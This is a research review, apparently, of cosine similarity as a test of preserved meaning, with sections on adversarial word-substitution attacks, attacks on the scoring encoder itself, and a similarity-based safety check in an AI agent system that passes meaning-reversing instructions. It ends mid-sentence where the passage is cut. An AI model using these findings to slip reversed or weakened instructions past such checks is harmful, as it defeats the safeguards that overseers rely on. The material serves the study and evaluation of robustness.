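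They propose several remedies. One is to train the model on cosine similarity. Another is to compute cosines between rows of the predicted table XABᵀ, which rescaling the embeddings does not change. In the small example, the users' rows are (4, 2) and (2, 4), with a cosine of 0.8 in all four versions. A third is to correct for item popularity before or during training, since normalising the finished embeddings is too late.

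The proof covers linear models trained on dot products. Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, where different layers may have different penalties, but they did not test this.

### What training on cosine fixes

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026), a direct reply, accepts the result but attributes the problem to the training objective instead of the measure. Requiring every item embedding to have norm 1 during training generally rules out a rescaling, because it would change the norms. Normalising the vectors after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary stretch has already changed their directions. In the table above, dividing each item vector by its norm leaves the cosines unchanged at 0, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.98.

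The proof has a gap because it omits the case where stretching one coordinate offsets shrinking another. The items (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707) have norm 1 and a cosine of 0. Multiplying their first coordinates by 1.225 and their second by 0.707 gives (0.866, 0.5) and (0.866, −0.5), which also have norm 1 but a cosine of 0.5. This should rarely matter in practice, because every item adds an equation that the rescaling must satisfy. With many more items than dimensions, the only solution is usually to leave the vectors unchanged.

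Bouhsine concludes that cosine is safe for encoders that normalise during training, such as CLIP, SimCLR and the sentence-transformers family. He concedes that it is unsafe for recommenders trained on dot products and for deep networks in which several kinds of regularisation each impose their own scaling. Steck and colleagues similarly attribute the problem to freedom in how the embeddings are scaled, and recommend training on cosine. Removing that freedom makes the score well defined, but doesn't ensure that it reflects meaning or harm. The fix also applies only to the final embedding, not to the hidden layers.

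### Deep networks

Models other than matrix factorisation can also make the same predictions with different cosines between their embeddings. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) considers models that compute probabilities by applying softmax to dot products between an input's embedding and a vector for each possible output, as many classifiers and language models do. If two such models give identical probabilities for every input, and their output vectors span the whole space, their embeddings are related by an invertible linear map. Such a map can stretch and shear the space, which can change the cosines. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in a model that predicts which words occur together.

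Nielsen and colleagues also prove that two models with almost identical predictions can have embeddings that no linear map relates. They found substantial differences of this kind between some CIFAR-10 classifiers with similar accuracy. In synthetic experiments, though, wider networks learned more similar embeddings, so the embeddings of large trained models may differ less than the theorems allow.

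In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) applied an invertible linear map to a hidden layer of a trained network and its inverse to the classifier above, which left all predictions the same but changed the cosines between pairs of images. The average change was 0.133 in a small network for handwritten digits and 0.050 in a convolutional network for CIFAR-10. With a stronger map, which stretched some directions 20 times as much as others, the average change rose to 0.081 and about 37% of the images got a different nearest neighbour.

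This confirms that the function a deep network computes doesn't determine its cosine similarities. But Cain chose the maps himself, so the experiment doesn't show how far ordinary training runs differ. He also notes that normalisation layers and residual connections in large transformers may limit which maps are possible.

He suggests whitening as a standard choice of coordinates. Whitening rescales the space so that the embeddings of a sample are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. In the small case, it turns all four pairs of item vectors back into (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. As with the separate penalty, this makes the value unique but not necessarily right.

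A model already in use has fixed weights, so the cosine between two of its embeddings is a definite number. Experiments are needed to determine whether that number reflects what the model does with the embeddings. Nastase and Merlo (2025) tested this on BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and Electra in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*. They represented each sentence in three ways: by the average of its token embeddings, by a special token meant to stand for the whole sentence, and by one random token. They compared these representations by cosine, then trained simple classifiers on each for 216 linguistic tasks.

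In Electra and DeBERTa, the average and special-token embeddings were almost perpendicular, but classifiers trained on them performed about equally well. In RoBERTa, the two embeddings had a high cosine, but their classifiers performed very differently. The similar performance in Electra and DeBERTa may be partly because each classifier adapted to its own kind of embedding, which the task head of a model under attack cannot do. However, in a separate test of sentence structure, a system trained on one kind of Electra embedding also worked on the others. The three kinds of embedding aren't adversarial versions of one another, so the results don't predict how an attack would behave, but they are good evidence that a low cosine doesn't imply lost information.

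### Frequent words

An encoder's training data also influence its scores. The best evidence is from an older model, BERT. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) found that cosine understates the similarity of words that were common in BERT's training text.

The researchers used about 5,400 sentence pairs from the Word-in-Context dataset. Both sentences in a pair contain the same word, and experts had recorded whether it has the same meaning in both. For example, "carry" has different meanings in "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". For each pair, the researchers computed the cosine between BERT's two embeddings of the word and compared it with the word's estimated frequency in the training text.

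The cosine fell as word frequency rose, both for pairs with the same meaning and for pairs with different meanings. Frequency alone explained 13% and 14% of the variation, respectively. The effect persisted when the researchers controlled for the word's number of senses, its part of speech and whether its form was the same in both sentences. A cosine threshold of 0.8 best separated same from different meanings. In the tenth of examples with the most frequent words, experts had judged 54% to have the same meaning, but only 25% passed the threshold.

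A second dataset, with human similarity ratings from 1 to 10, gave the same result for pairs of different words. It also showed that the bias is hard to correct. Adding frequency to a linear prediction of the human ratings raised the explained variation only from 44.3% to 44.6%.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that BERT spreads the uses of a common word over a larger region of the embedding space. They took ten occurrences of each of 39,621 words and computed the smallest ball containing each word's ten embeddings. The ball's radius correlated at 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. Their argument for why larger balls lead to lower cosines covers only two dimensions, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

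If sentence encoders inherit this bias, a common replacement word would tend to score lower than a rarer one that preserves the meaning equally well, so a cosine filter would favour rare words. Zhou and colleagues measured word embeddings in one BERT model, and recent encoders may behave differently.

### One threshold, six encoders

Normalising during training doesn't put encoders on a common scale. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, gave six widely used text encoders the same 1,379 sentence pairs from the STS benchmark, with human ratings rescaled from 0 to 1. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 with one encoder and 0.189 with another.

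The table shows the results when a system accepts every pair with a score of at least 0.8. Precision is the share of accepted pairs that people also rated at least 0.8. The last column gives precision after Tacheny's proposed correction.

| Encoder | Rank correlation with human ratings | Pairs accepted | Precision | Precision after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 0.813 | 17.5% | 73.4% | 80.3% |
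| paraphrase-mpnet | 0.861 | 26.1% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| all-MiniLM | 0.819 | 26.9% | 63.9% | 85.0% |
| bge-base | 0.859 | 41.8% | 52.3% | 84.9% |
| e5-base | 0.864 | 82.6% | 29.6% | 84.7% |
| gte-base | 0.854 | 84.5% | 29.0% | 82.8% |

With e5-base, a threshold of 0.8 barely filters anything, although this encoder orders the pairs slightly better than the other five. Its developers trained it with a contrastive loss, so its cosines are well defined in Bouhsine's sense, but they fall in a narrow band near the top of the scale. A filter at 0.8 is therefore much easier for an attacker to pass if it uses e5-base rather than all-mpnet.

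Tacheny's correction uses a separate increasing function for each encoder to convert that encoder's cosines into human ratings. He fitted these functions on 5,749 other pairs. After this calibration, the same threshold has nearly the same precision with every encoder, and the embeddings don't need to be recomputed.

The calibrated scores depend on the human ratings used to calibrate them. On two datasets with different instructions for the raters, the calibrated scores stayed close to one another across encoders but were too low. For three of the six encoders, they were further from the human ratings than the raw cosines were. None of the datasets contained adversarial texts, so anyone using calibrated scores to filter attacks would need human ratings of attacked texts.

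Calibration also can't fix disagreements about order. Two encoders disagreed about which of two sentence pairs was more similar in 8.0% to 14.8% of comparisons, depending on the encoders. Calibrating with an increasing function doesn't change the order of an encoder's scores, so these disagreements remain. They may well be more common among attacks, because adversarial versions of a text are usually all close to the original, while the benchmark's pairs range from unrelated to nearly identical, which makes many comparisons easy.

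### Encoders that disagree about attacks

Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) give an example of such a conflict in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*. They scored two edits of "This movie is so good" with the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) and with their own encoder, SPE, which averages the embeddings of seven text classifiers.

| New last word | USE | SPE |
|---|---|---|
| bad | 0.90 | 0.63 |
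| tasty | 0.89 | 0.95 |

USE puts the reversal of the sentence's meaning marginally ahead of the odd but positive "tasty", and SPE puts it far behind.

They also ran complete TextFooler attacks with different scoring encoders. TextFooler replaces words with near-synonyms until the victim model's answer changes, and accepts only texts that pass a similarity filter. The victim models were RoBERTa classifiers for four kinds of text. The filter used USE, SPE or BERTScore, which matches individual word embeddings by cosine. Five people then rated 100 successful texts from each combination of classifier and filter, and the researchers estimated the share of attempts that both fooled the classifier and kept the meaning. The table gives the attack success rate, followed by this human-confirmed rate.

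| Texts | USE | BERTScore | SPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% / 20.4% | 64.2% / 18.6% | 68.3% / 30.7% |
| Hate speech | 69.1% / 27.0% | 65.8% / 37.5% | 65.6% / 45.9% |
| Film reviews | 96.4% / 41.5% | 92.7% / 38.9% | 89.0% / 61.4% |
| Yelp reviews | 90.5% / 7.2% | 89.8% / 7.2% | 87.4% / 36.7% |

The attack with USE had the highest success rate on all four kinds of text, but the attack with SPE always had the highest human-confirmed rate, so a researcher who looked only at success rates would have picked the wrong filter.

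The comparison somewhat favors SPE. One of its seven classifiers was trained on Yelp reviews and another on film reviews, which gave it an advantage on two of the four tests, though it also led on the tweets. The filter also affects the search for replacements, so the three encoders scored different adversarial texts. With a stricter version of the attack, the success rate was at most 2.6% with USE and between 8.2% and 12.6% with SPE. Some of that gap may be because the thresholds weren't equally strict.

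*From Insight to Exploit* (2025) scored the same adversarial texts with BERTScore, USE and a language model acting as judge, and concluded that BERTScore and cosine similarity do not reflect the quality of the texts. But the paper's attack uses the same judge to keep its texts similar to the originals, so the judge is not a neutral reference. Morris and colleagues explained in 2020 that each measure needs its own threshold, found by asking people. *SPARTA* (2025) notes that studies that filter paraphrases already adapt their thresholds to the encoder.

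Outside adversarial work, *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) ranks text generators by how closely their output resembles human text, using five encoders and four statistical distances. With the encoder fixed, the four distances produced almost the same ranking (average rank correlation 0.97), but changing the encoder moved several generators substantially in the ranking. These distances compare whole collections of texts and don't include cosine, but the result suggests that replacing cosine with another formula may matter less than replacing the encoder.

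The choice of encoder doesn't always matter. *ABCD* (2026) describes a test in which a language model answers a multiple-choice question in a full sentence and a similarity model finds the closest option. Changing the similarity model or the formula made little difference. The similarity model only has to find the best match among a few distinct options, which is easier than deciding whether two nearly identical texts differ in meaning.

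### Shared blind spots

A scoring encoder is most misleading when it makes the same mistakes as the victim model. Suppose an edit changes a text's meaning and therefore its correct label, but the victim's prediction stays the same. If the scoring encoder's embedding also barely changes, the cosine stays high. The evaluation then treats the meaning as unchanged and counts the victim's wrong answer as robustness.

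Some encoders give high similarity scores to sentences with opposite meanings. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports scores from SONAR, a sentence encoder, for a long sentence saying that funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96, while negating one of the two versions gave 0.98. In this one example, a filter based on SONAR would have ranked the negation above the rewording.

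The opposite error makes an attack look weaker than it is. Suppose a misspelling that wouldn't change how a human reader understands the text moves the victim model's embedding far enough to change its answer. A scoring encoder with the same weakness gives the misspelled text a low cosine similarity to the original, so the filter rejects it as a change of meaning and the attempt counts as a failure.

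Using a different model as the scoring encoder reduces this risk only if the two models have different weaknesses. Herel and colleagues attribute the poor performance of both USE and BERTScore to learning largely by predicting text from its context, which places words of opposite meaning close together. If they are right, either encoder would be a poor check on the other, even though the two come from different developers and have different designs.

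## Do adversarial texts that pass a cosine threshold keep their meaning?

Adversarial texts that pass a cosine threshold often don't keep the meaning of the original. A threshold removes most unrelated replacement words, but it poorly separates synonyms from related words that change the meaning. Stricter thresholds preserve the meaning better, but attacks succeed much less often.

### How word-substitution attacks use cosine

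A word-substitution attack such as TextFooler lists candidate replacements for each word, then replaces words one at a time, usually starting with those that most affect the target model's output. After each replacement, it checks a set of constraints, and it stops when a version of the text satisfies them all and fools the model.

These constraints can include two cosine similarity filters. A word filter compares the embeddings of the original word and its replacement. A sentence filter compares the embeddings of the original and altered texts, or of a short stretch around the replaced word. *BERT is Robust!* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) tested four attacks with the following minimum cosines.

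| Attack | Source of candidate words | Word filter | Sentence filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 nearest word embeddings | 0.5 | 0.878 |
| PWWS | Synonyms in the WordNet dictionary | none | none |
| BERT-Attack | 48 predictions by BERT | none | 0.2 |
| BAE | 50 predictions by BERT | none | 0.936 |

The sentence filters use the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE). TextFooler's cosine threshold of 0.878 comes from a threshold of 0.841 on a different scale, 1 − θ/180°, where θ is the angle between the two sentence embeddings in degrees.

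### Why invalid substitutions raise the success rate

One film review called its subject "always watchable yet hardly memorable", and a BERT classifier labelled it negative. TextFooler changed "hardly" to "just", and the classifier switched to positive with 99.8% confidence. Morris and colleagues list this pair among ten randomly chosen attempts. It counts as a successful attack, but "just memorable" is more favourable than "hardly memorable", so the new label may well be correct.

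An invalid substitution can cause a correct answer to be counted as an error. Loose filters also give the attack more words to try, including words that were rare in the victim model's training data. In Hauser and colleagues' tests on news texts, the median word that TextFooler replaced appeared 736 times in the classifier's training data, while the median replacement appeared 18 times.

Loose filters can also make one attack look better than another. TextFooler's developers reported a higher success rate than had been reported for an earlier attack, GeneticAttack, but the lead came from TextFooler's looser filters. When Morris and colleagues ran both search methods on the same film reviews with the same filters, GeneticAttack's search succeeded more often with both loose filters (95.0% against 91.1%) and strict ones (12.0% against 10.6%), though it needed at least 40 times as many queries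 to the victim model.

### Which replacements the word filter catches

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested the two filters separately. They used an existing collection of attacks on a BERT classifier that sorts news items from the AG-News dataset into four topics. TextFooler had attacked the 7,600 test items with a success rate of 81.4%, replacing about 9 of the 39 words in an average item.

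For each word that TextFooler had replaced, Chiang and Lee collected synonyms from WordNet, both for the sense used in the text and for the word's other senses. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" is a synonym for "recommend" in the sense used, while "urge" is a synonym only for another sense, as in recommending that people stay at home. Chiang and Lee also collected antonyms, other forms of the same word, and random frequent and rare words from the news texts. They counted only synonyms in the right sense as valid.

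They then used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well a threshold on word cosine separates valid synonyms from each of the other types. Precision is the share of accepted words that are valid, and recall is the share of valid words that the filter accepts. The curve plots one against the other as the threshold changes. A perfect filter scores 1, and Chiang and Lee give 0.5 as the score for guessing.

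| Type of invalid replacement | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.980 |
| Random rare word | 0.919 |
| Random frequent word | 0.900 |
| Synonym in the wrong sense | 0.627 |
| Other form of the same word | 0.433 |

The filter is good at rejecting antonyms and random words but poor at rejecting words that are synonyms only in a different sense. TextFooler's word embeddings have one vector for each word, whatever its sense, so the cosine between "recommend" and "urge" is the same in every sentence, and no threshold on it can account for context.

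The score of 0.433 means that other forms of a word tend to have higher cosines than real synonyms, so a stricter threshold favours them. Swapping in another form of the same word mostly keeps the meaning but breaks the grammar. A stricter version of TextFooler turned "oil market" into "oil marketed" and "Recall Vote" into "Recall Voted". Its grammar checker should have prevented this, but it found only 0.97 errors per item when Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each of 1,039 correct news items.

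The filters have to remove many bad candidates. Among a word's 30 nearest neighbors in the embedding space, Chiang and Lee found an average of 0.22 synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 in the wrong sense. About 27 were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the word. Some of those may still be acceptable in context, since WordNet is a strict standard and nobody rated them by hand. But even with PWWS, which takes its candidates from WordNet, 75% of the 26,600 replacements in successful attacks were synonyms in the wrong sense.

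### Why the sentence filter misses antonyms

To test the sentence filter, Chiang and Lee started from the original news items and replaced one to ten of the words that TextFooler had changed, using one type of replacement at a time. Like TextFooler, they computed the USE cosine between the original and altered text in a 15-word window around the latest replacement.

The average cosine fell as more words were replaced, but it depended little on the type of replacement. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms, and synonyms for the wrong sense of a word scored as high as synonyms for the right sense. Other forms of the same word scored highest. Even when the replacements were random frequent words, the average stayed above roughly 0.80, while attacks often use thresholds around 0.85 or lower.

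An average of 0.80 is below TextFooler's threshold of 0.878, so that filter would reject many texts full of random words, but it would reject few texts with antonyms. The cosine distributions for the different types of replacement overlapped heavily, both with one replacement and with eight, so no threshold could separate valid from invalid texts. The cosines were even higher when Chiang and Lee embedded the whole text instead of a window.

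The word filter catches antonyms because researchers adjusted its embeddings to do so. Ordinary word embeddings place opposites such as "good" and "bad" close together. A correction called counter-fitting pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart, ideally until synonyms have a cosine of 1 and antonyms a cosine of 0. The score of 0.980 mostly confirms that this adjustment worked.

Sentence encoders usually have no such correction. As Chiang and Lee point out, encoders are rarely trained to distinguish sentences that share most of their words. When one word in a 15-word window is replaced, the other 14 stay the same, so an encoder has to give the changed word a great deal of weight to produce a low cosine.

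Fine-tuning on human similarity ratings can reduce the problem. Two smaller encoders trained this way separated antonyms from synonyms better than USE did, although at least one still confused the right and wrong senses of a word. Two stronger general-purpose encoders, all-MiniLM-L12-v2 and all-mpnet-base-v2, behaved much like USE.

An attack that uses only a sentence filter therefore has little protection against antonyms. BERT-Attack and BAE choose words that BERT predicts would fit the context, and an antonym often fits. Fewer than one in 300 of BERT's candidates were antonyms, but neither attack has a word filter to remove them.

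### What human readers thought of the texts

Morris and colleagues had ten people judge each of 100 successful examples for every combination of attack and dataset. The judges saw the original and altered texts side by side and rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. A rating of 4 meant "agree". TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70, although both attacks were supposed to preserve meaning.

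Earlier studies reported better results, and the wording of the question put to human raters may explain some of the difference. Morris and colleagues note that people tend to call two texts "similar" if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ. Encoders can also give such pairs high similarity scores.

Hauser and colleagues had people rate individual replacements instead of whole texts. For each of four attacks on BERT, they showed 100 replacements, each with a short stretch of the surrounding text. Five people rated how strongly they agreed that each replacement preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). The table gives these ratings with each attack's success rate on AG-News.

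| Attack | Attack success rate | Average rating | Replacements rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 65.0% | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.4% | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 14.3% | 1.85 | 3% |

BAE had the strictest sentence filter, with a minimum cosine of 0.936, but the lowest ratings. It takes candidate words from BERT's predictions, which can fit a sentence without meaning the same as the words they replace, and the high cosine threshold didn't compensate for poor candidates.

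From these ratings, Hauser and colleagues estimated that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks were invalid. They counted a text as valid only if every replacement in it had an average rating of at least 5, and they assumed that the replacements were independent. If 24% of replacements are valid, a text with one replacement has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two has 5.8%, and a text with three has 1.4%. Averaging over the actual numbers of replacements, they estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks and 1% of BAE's were valid.

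The estimate of 4% is probably too low. Valid replacements may cluster in the same texts, because some texts are easier to paraphrase than others. In the extreme case, 24% of the texts would contain only valid replacements and the rest only invalid ones, so 24% of texts would be valid. Hauser and colleagues argue that the estimate is instead too high, because several small changes can add up to a change of meaning. But the ratings of complete texts by Herel and colleagues, who used TextFooler with the USE filter against a different classifier, imply that between 8% and 43% of successful adversarial texts kept their meaning, depending on the dataset. The exact share is uncertain, but in all of these ratings most successful texts did not keep their meaning.

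### What stricter thresholds did

Morris and colleagues used human ratings to choose new thresholds. They first asked people about pairs of words and chose a minimum word cosine of 0.9. They then generated texts at sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had people rate 100 texts at each. At 0.98, readers agreed on average that the texts kept their meaning. The 0.98 threshold applies to the BERT-based sentence encoder they used.

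The researchers added these thresholds and a grammar checker to a new version of TextFooler. On three sets of reviews, the average rating rose from 3.05–3.41 to 3.94–4.18, but the attack success rate fell sharply. The last two columns of the table show the results after they removed one of the filters.

| Reviews | Original TextFooler | All stricter filters | Without the sentence filter | Without the word filter |
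|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 45.0% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 22.9% | 74.6% |
| Movie Review | 86.6% | 10.6% | 28.7% | 52.9% |

The word filter was much stricter than the sentence filter. Without it, the attack on IMDB succeeded slightly more often than the original TextFooler, even with the sentence threshold still at 0.98. A study that reports only a high sentence cosine therefore omits the stricter check.

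Hauser and colleagues found another reason for TextFooler's high success rate. The implementation they ran compared each altered text with the previous version, not with the original. Small changes can then add up, and two steps, each with a cosine of 0.878 to the text before it, could lower the cosine with the original to 0.54. Chiang and Lee list TextFooler as comparing with the original, so implementations may differ.

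Comparing the adversarial texts with the originals at the same threshold reduced the success rate from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG-News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. Hauser and colleagues then made both thresholds stricter.

| Minimum word cosine | Minimum sentence cosine | Success on AG-News | Success on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 22.5% | 42.6% |
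| 0.7 | 0.90 | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 7.5% | 11.1% |

The first row is almost the same as TextFooler's original result. Checking only against the previous version had made the sentence filter nearly useless.

Hauser and colleagues conclude that BERT is much more robust than research on attacks suggests. This conclusion is fair for these word-substitution attacks, but the low success rates don't rule out successful attacks that rewrite whole sentences. Strict filters also reject some valid replacements, so they can make a model look more robust than it is.

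### Higher cosine did go with better replacements

Hauser and colleagues also found evidence in favour of cosine. They took the 400 replacements that people had rated in context, grouped them by cosine, and calculated the share of valid ones in each group. The share rose strongly with both the word cosine and the USE sentence cosine. Some replacements with fairly low cosines were also valid, and Hauser and colleagues criticise the thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98 for excluding them.

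This finding is compatible with Chiang and Lee's. The 400 replacements came from attacks with very different filters and included many words unrelated to the originals. Chiang and Lee also found that word cosine separates random words from synonyms well, with scores of 0.900 and 0.919, so it correlates with validity in a mixed collection. It does much worse when all the candidates are related to the original word, as they are after a first round of filtering.

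The two cosines also tend to rise together, and Hauser and colleagues warn that they analysed each one without holding the other constant. A high sentence cosine may partly reflect a good replacement word, so the sentence filter may contribute less than its correlation suggests.

### Attacking the scoring encoder

An attacker can also search for errors in the filter itself. John Morris, first author of the human evaluation described above, did this in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020). As Chiang and Lee describe it, his attack replaces words in a sentence with their antonyms and looks for the replacements that keep the cosine with the original as high as possible. The attack targets the scoring encoder instead of a classifier, and it succeeds if the meaning changes but the score stays high.

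Chiang and Lee tested how the filter behaves during an ordinary attack, so they replaced only words that TextFooler had changed and didn't search for high scores. Morris's attack instead searched for the filter's worst errors and could choose any word that had a suitable antonym, so it doesn't measure how often those errors occur in practice.

An attack can exploit a filter's errors even if it isn't designed to. Suppose a filter wrongly accepts 5% of edits that change the meaning, and an attack tries 50 such edits on one text. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The attack then keeps whichever accepted edit fools the victim model. A filter that rejects 95% of a fixed set of such edits may therefore fail on most texts when an attacker can keep trying.

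### Negation in newer encoders

Encoders have improved a great deal on standard benchmarks since USE and BERT. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the weakness remains, although the best encoders capture some of the difference between a reversal and a paraphrase.

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested eight general-purpose encoders, including models from the GTE, BGE and E5 families, and two older ones. He took sentence pairs from the STS-B benchmark, used a tool to negate the first sentence of each pair, and checked whether the original first sentence had a higher cosine with its partner or with its negation.

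People rated the pair "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. With gte-base, the paraphrase had a cosine similarity of 0.82 and the negation 0.94. Eight of the nine encoders scored the negation higher than the paraphrase in this example, and the ninth gave both 0.95.

The full results are less extreme. For pairs that people had rated between 0.8 and 1, the paraphrase scored higher than the negation in 77% of cases. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation scored higher in 52% of cases. The encoders distinguish negation to some extent, but they still represent a negated sentence as roughly equivalent to the original. All the negated sentences had cosines between 0.6 and 1, so a threshold that excludes them would also exclude many paraphrases.

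Cao also found that the embeddings contain more information about negation than cosine similarity captures. He calculated how much each dimension helped score paraphrases above negations and gave the helpful dimensions more weight. This substantially improved the results without retraining the encoder. He recommends the new weights only for tasks where negation matters, because search and topic classification rely on the original weighting.

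### Changed numbers

*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 encoders on 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For the question "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the right answer mentions a 20% stake and the wrong one a 5% stake. An encoder passes if the right answer has the higher cosine similarity to the question.

Average accuracy was 54%, barely better than guessing. Encoders built from large language models reached 56%, and the smaller, BERT-like ones reached 51%. Accuracy also varied with the format of the number. It averaged 50% for four-digit integers and 62% for numbers such as 0.8, where the best encoder reached 74%.

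This task is harder than detecting a changed number, because an encoder could give the 20% and 5% answers clearly different embeddings without placing the 20% answer closer to "over 15%". The test shows that cosine is unreliable for checking whether a number satisfies a condition, but it doesn't compare changed numbers with paraphrases.

### Why reversals can score higher than paraphrases

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a safety check from a working system of AI agents, which are programs in which a language model carries out tasks in several steps. The check compares an instruction with its rewritten version and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60.

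The cosine check flagged none of the 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One replaced "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" with "Administer the study drug" and had a cosine of 0.9608. The cosines of all 56 were between 0.832 and 0.9997, above the threshold. The check also passed all 15 faithful rewrites, which had cosines from 0.869 to 0.993.

A better threshold wouldn't have solved the problem. For each type of change, the table gives the AUROC, which here is the probability that a meaning-breaking rewrite has a lower cosine than a faithful one. A value below 0.5 means the faithful rewrites tended to have the lower cosine. Frias had the second set of examples written without access to the first.

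| Change | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker obligation ("must" to "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

In both sets, changed quantities and weakened obligations were harder to catch than negation, the usual example of this weakness. Each value comes from only a few examples.

Frias explains the pattern by the number of words that change. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, whereas a faithful paraphrase may replace nearly every word. In his examples, a typical reversal and its original shared about 72% of their combined vocabulary, while a complete restatement and its original shared about 6%. An encoder that responds strongly to shared words will give the reversal a higher similarity score than the paraphrase, even if its embeddings also reflect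 the change of meaning.

To separate the two effects, he wrote 80 pairs in which the amount of shared vocabulary did not depend on whether the meaning had changed. On these balanced pairs, the encoders had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.815, compared with at most 0.04 in the naive comparison of close reversals with distant paraphrases. When both the reversal and the paraphrase shared about 72% of their words with the original, the two best encoders, versions of BGE and mxbai, scored between 0.79 and 0.90.

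This last result matters most for word-substitution attacks, because they always keep most of the original words. If TextFooler replaces 9 of a text's 39 different words with new ones, the two versions share 30 of the 48 different words across both, or about 63%. A good recent encoder might therefore separate valid from invalid adversarial texts better than USE did. However, Frias's examples did not come from a search for the encoder's errors, and each of the four combinations of meaning and overlap had only ten pairs per task.

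A fixed threshold still worked badly because the best threshold was very different for pairs with high and low overlap. At five thresholds used in real software, from 0.30 to 0.95, the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful pairs never exceeded 70%, and the median was 52.5%.

To correct for shared vocabulary, one rule combined cosine with word overlap. It reached 75% on the first set of rewrites but only 53% on the second set, which was written separately. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another also fell close to chance on the second set.

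### A recent study that relies on thresholds

Researchers still use cosine thresholds as a stand-in for preserved meaning. In 2025, Benfield and colleagues trained spam and fake-review classifiers against a simulated adversary that could alter up to ten training examples, provided that each kept a minimum cosine similarity to its original embedding. They intended this minimum to stop the adversary from producing nonsense, and tried values of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999.

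The classifiers trained against a limited adversary did better on later emails and reviews than classifiers with ordinary training, and generally better than those trained against an adversary with no limit. This supports limiting the adversary, but classification accuracy doesn't measure whether the altered examples kept their meaning. The adversary changed the embeddings directly, so an altered example may not correspond to any email or review.

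A very high threshold wouldn't guarantee that real text keeps its meaning either. One rewrite that broke the meaning scored 0.9997 with the encoder in Frias's safety check, so it would pass even a threshold of 0.999. Benfield and colleagues used a different encoder, which might give that rewrite a lower score. They suggest estimating the threshold from pairs of original and altered messages when available, but acknowledge that such pairs are rare in practice, since nobody has the earlier drafts of a spam email.

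## Is cosine similarity adequate when the attack or the attacked system uses it?

Cosine similarity is the right quantity to study when the attacked system ranks or accepts inputs by cosine, because the attacker has to change it to change the output. But the score alone doesn't show whether the attack worked. It has to cross a threshold or a competitor's score, and the change needed differs between inputs. If only the attack or a defence optimises cosine, improving it doesn't guarantee a stronger attack or a more robust model.

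### Systems that decide by cosine

Many search engines embed a query and return the passages whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to it. A face verifier accepts a person if the cosine between the embeddings of a new photograph and a stored one exceeds a threshold. CLIP compares an image's embedding with the embeddings of short texts, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose text scores highest.

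Some objections to cosine similarity don't apply when the attacked system uses it too. Changes in an embedding's norm affect neither the cosine nor the system's output, so the measure misses nothing that matters to the output. If the evaluation also uses the attacked system's own encoder, there is no second encoder that could distort the result.

The system's output depends on the cosine between the input's embedding and that of a reference, such as a query, a stored photograph or a class text. Many studies instead report the cosine between the input's embeddings before and after the perturbation. Rotating an embedding by some angle changes its angle to any reference by at most the same amount. A before-and-after cosine very close to 1 therefore guarantees that none of the system's scores changed much, although the output may still have changed.

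### How much change is enough

Suppose CLIP gives the true class a score of 0.30 and a rival class 0.28. An attack that lowers the true class's score by 0.03 without changing the rival's changes the prediction. If the rival had instead scored 0.10, the same attack would fail, because the true class would still lead by 0.17.

An attack can succeed while the image's cosine similarity with the true class rises. If the similarity rises from 0.30 to 0.31 for the true class and from 0.28 to 0.33 for a rival class, CLIP picks the rival. A researcher who recorded only the cosine with the true class would count this attack as a failure.

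The margin also determines how far the embedding has to turn. Let u be the image embedding and t₁ and t₂ the embeddings of the two class texts, all scaled to norm 1. The margin is u · (t₁ − t₂), and the prediction changes when it falls below zero. The smallest turn that achieves this has a sine of

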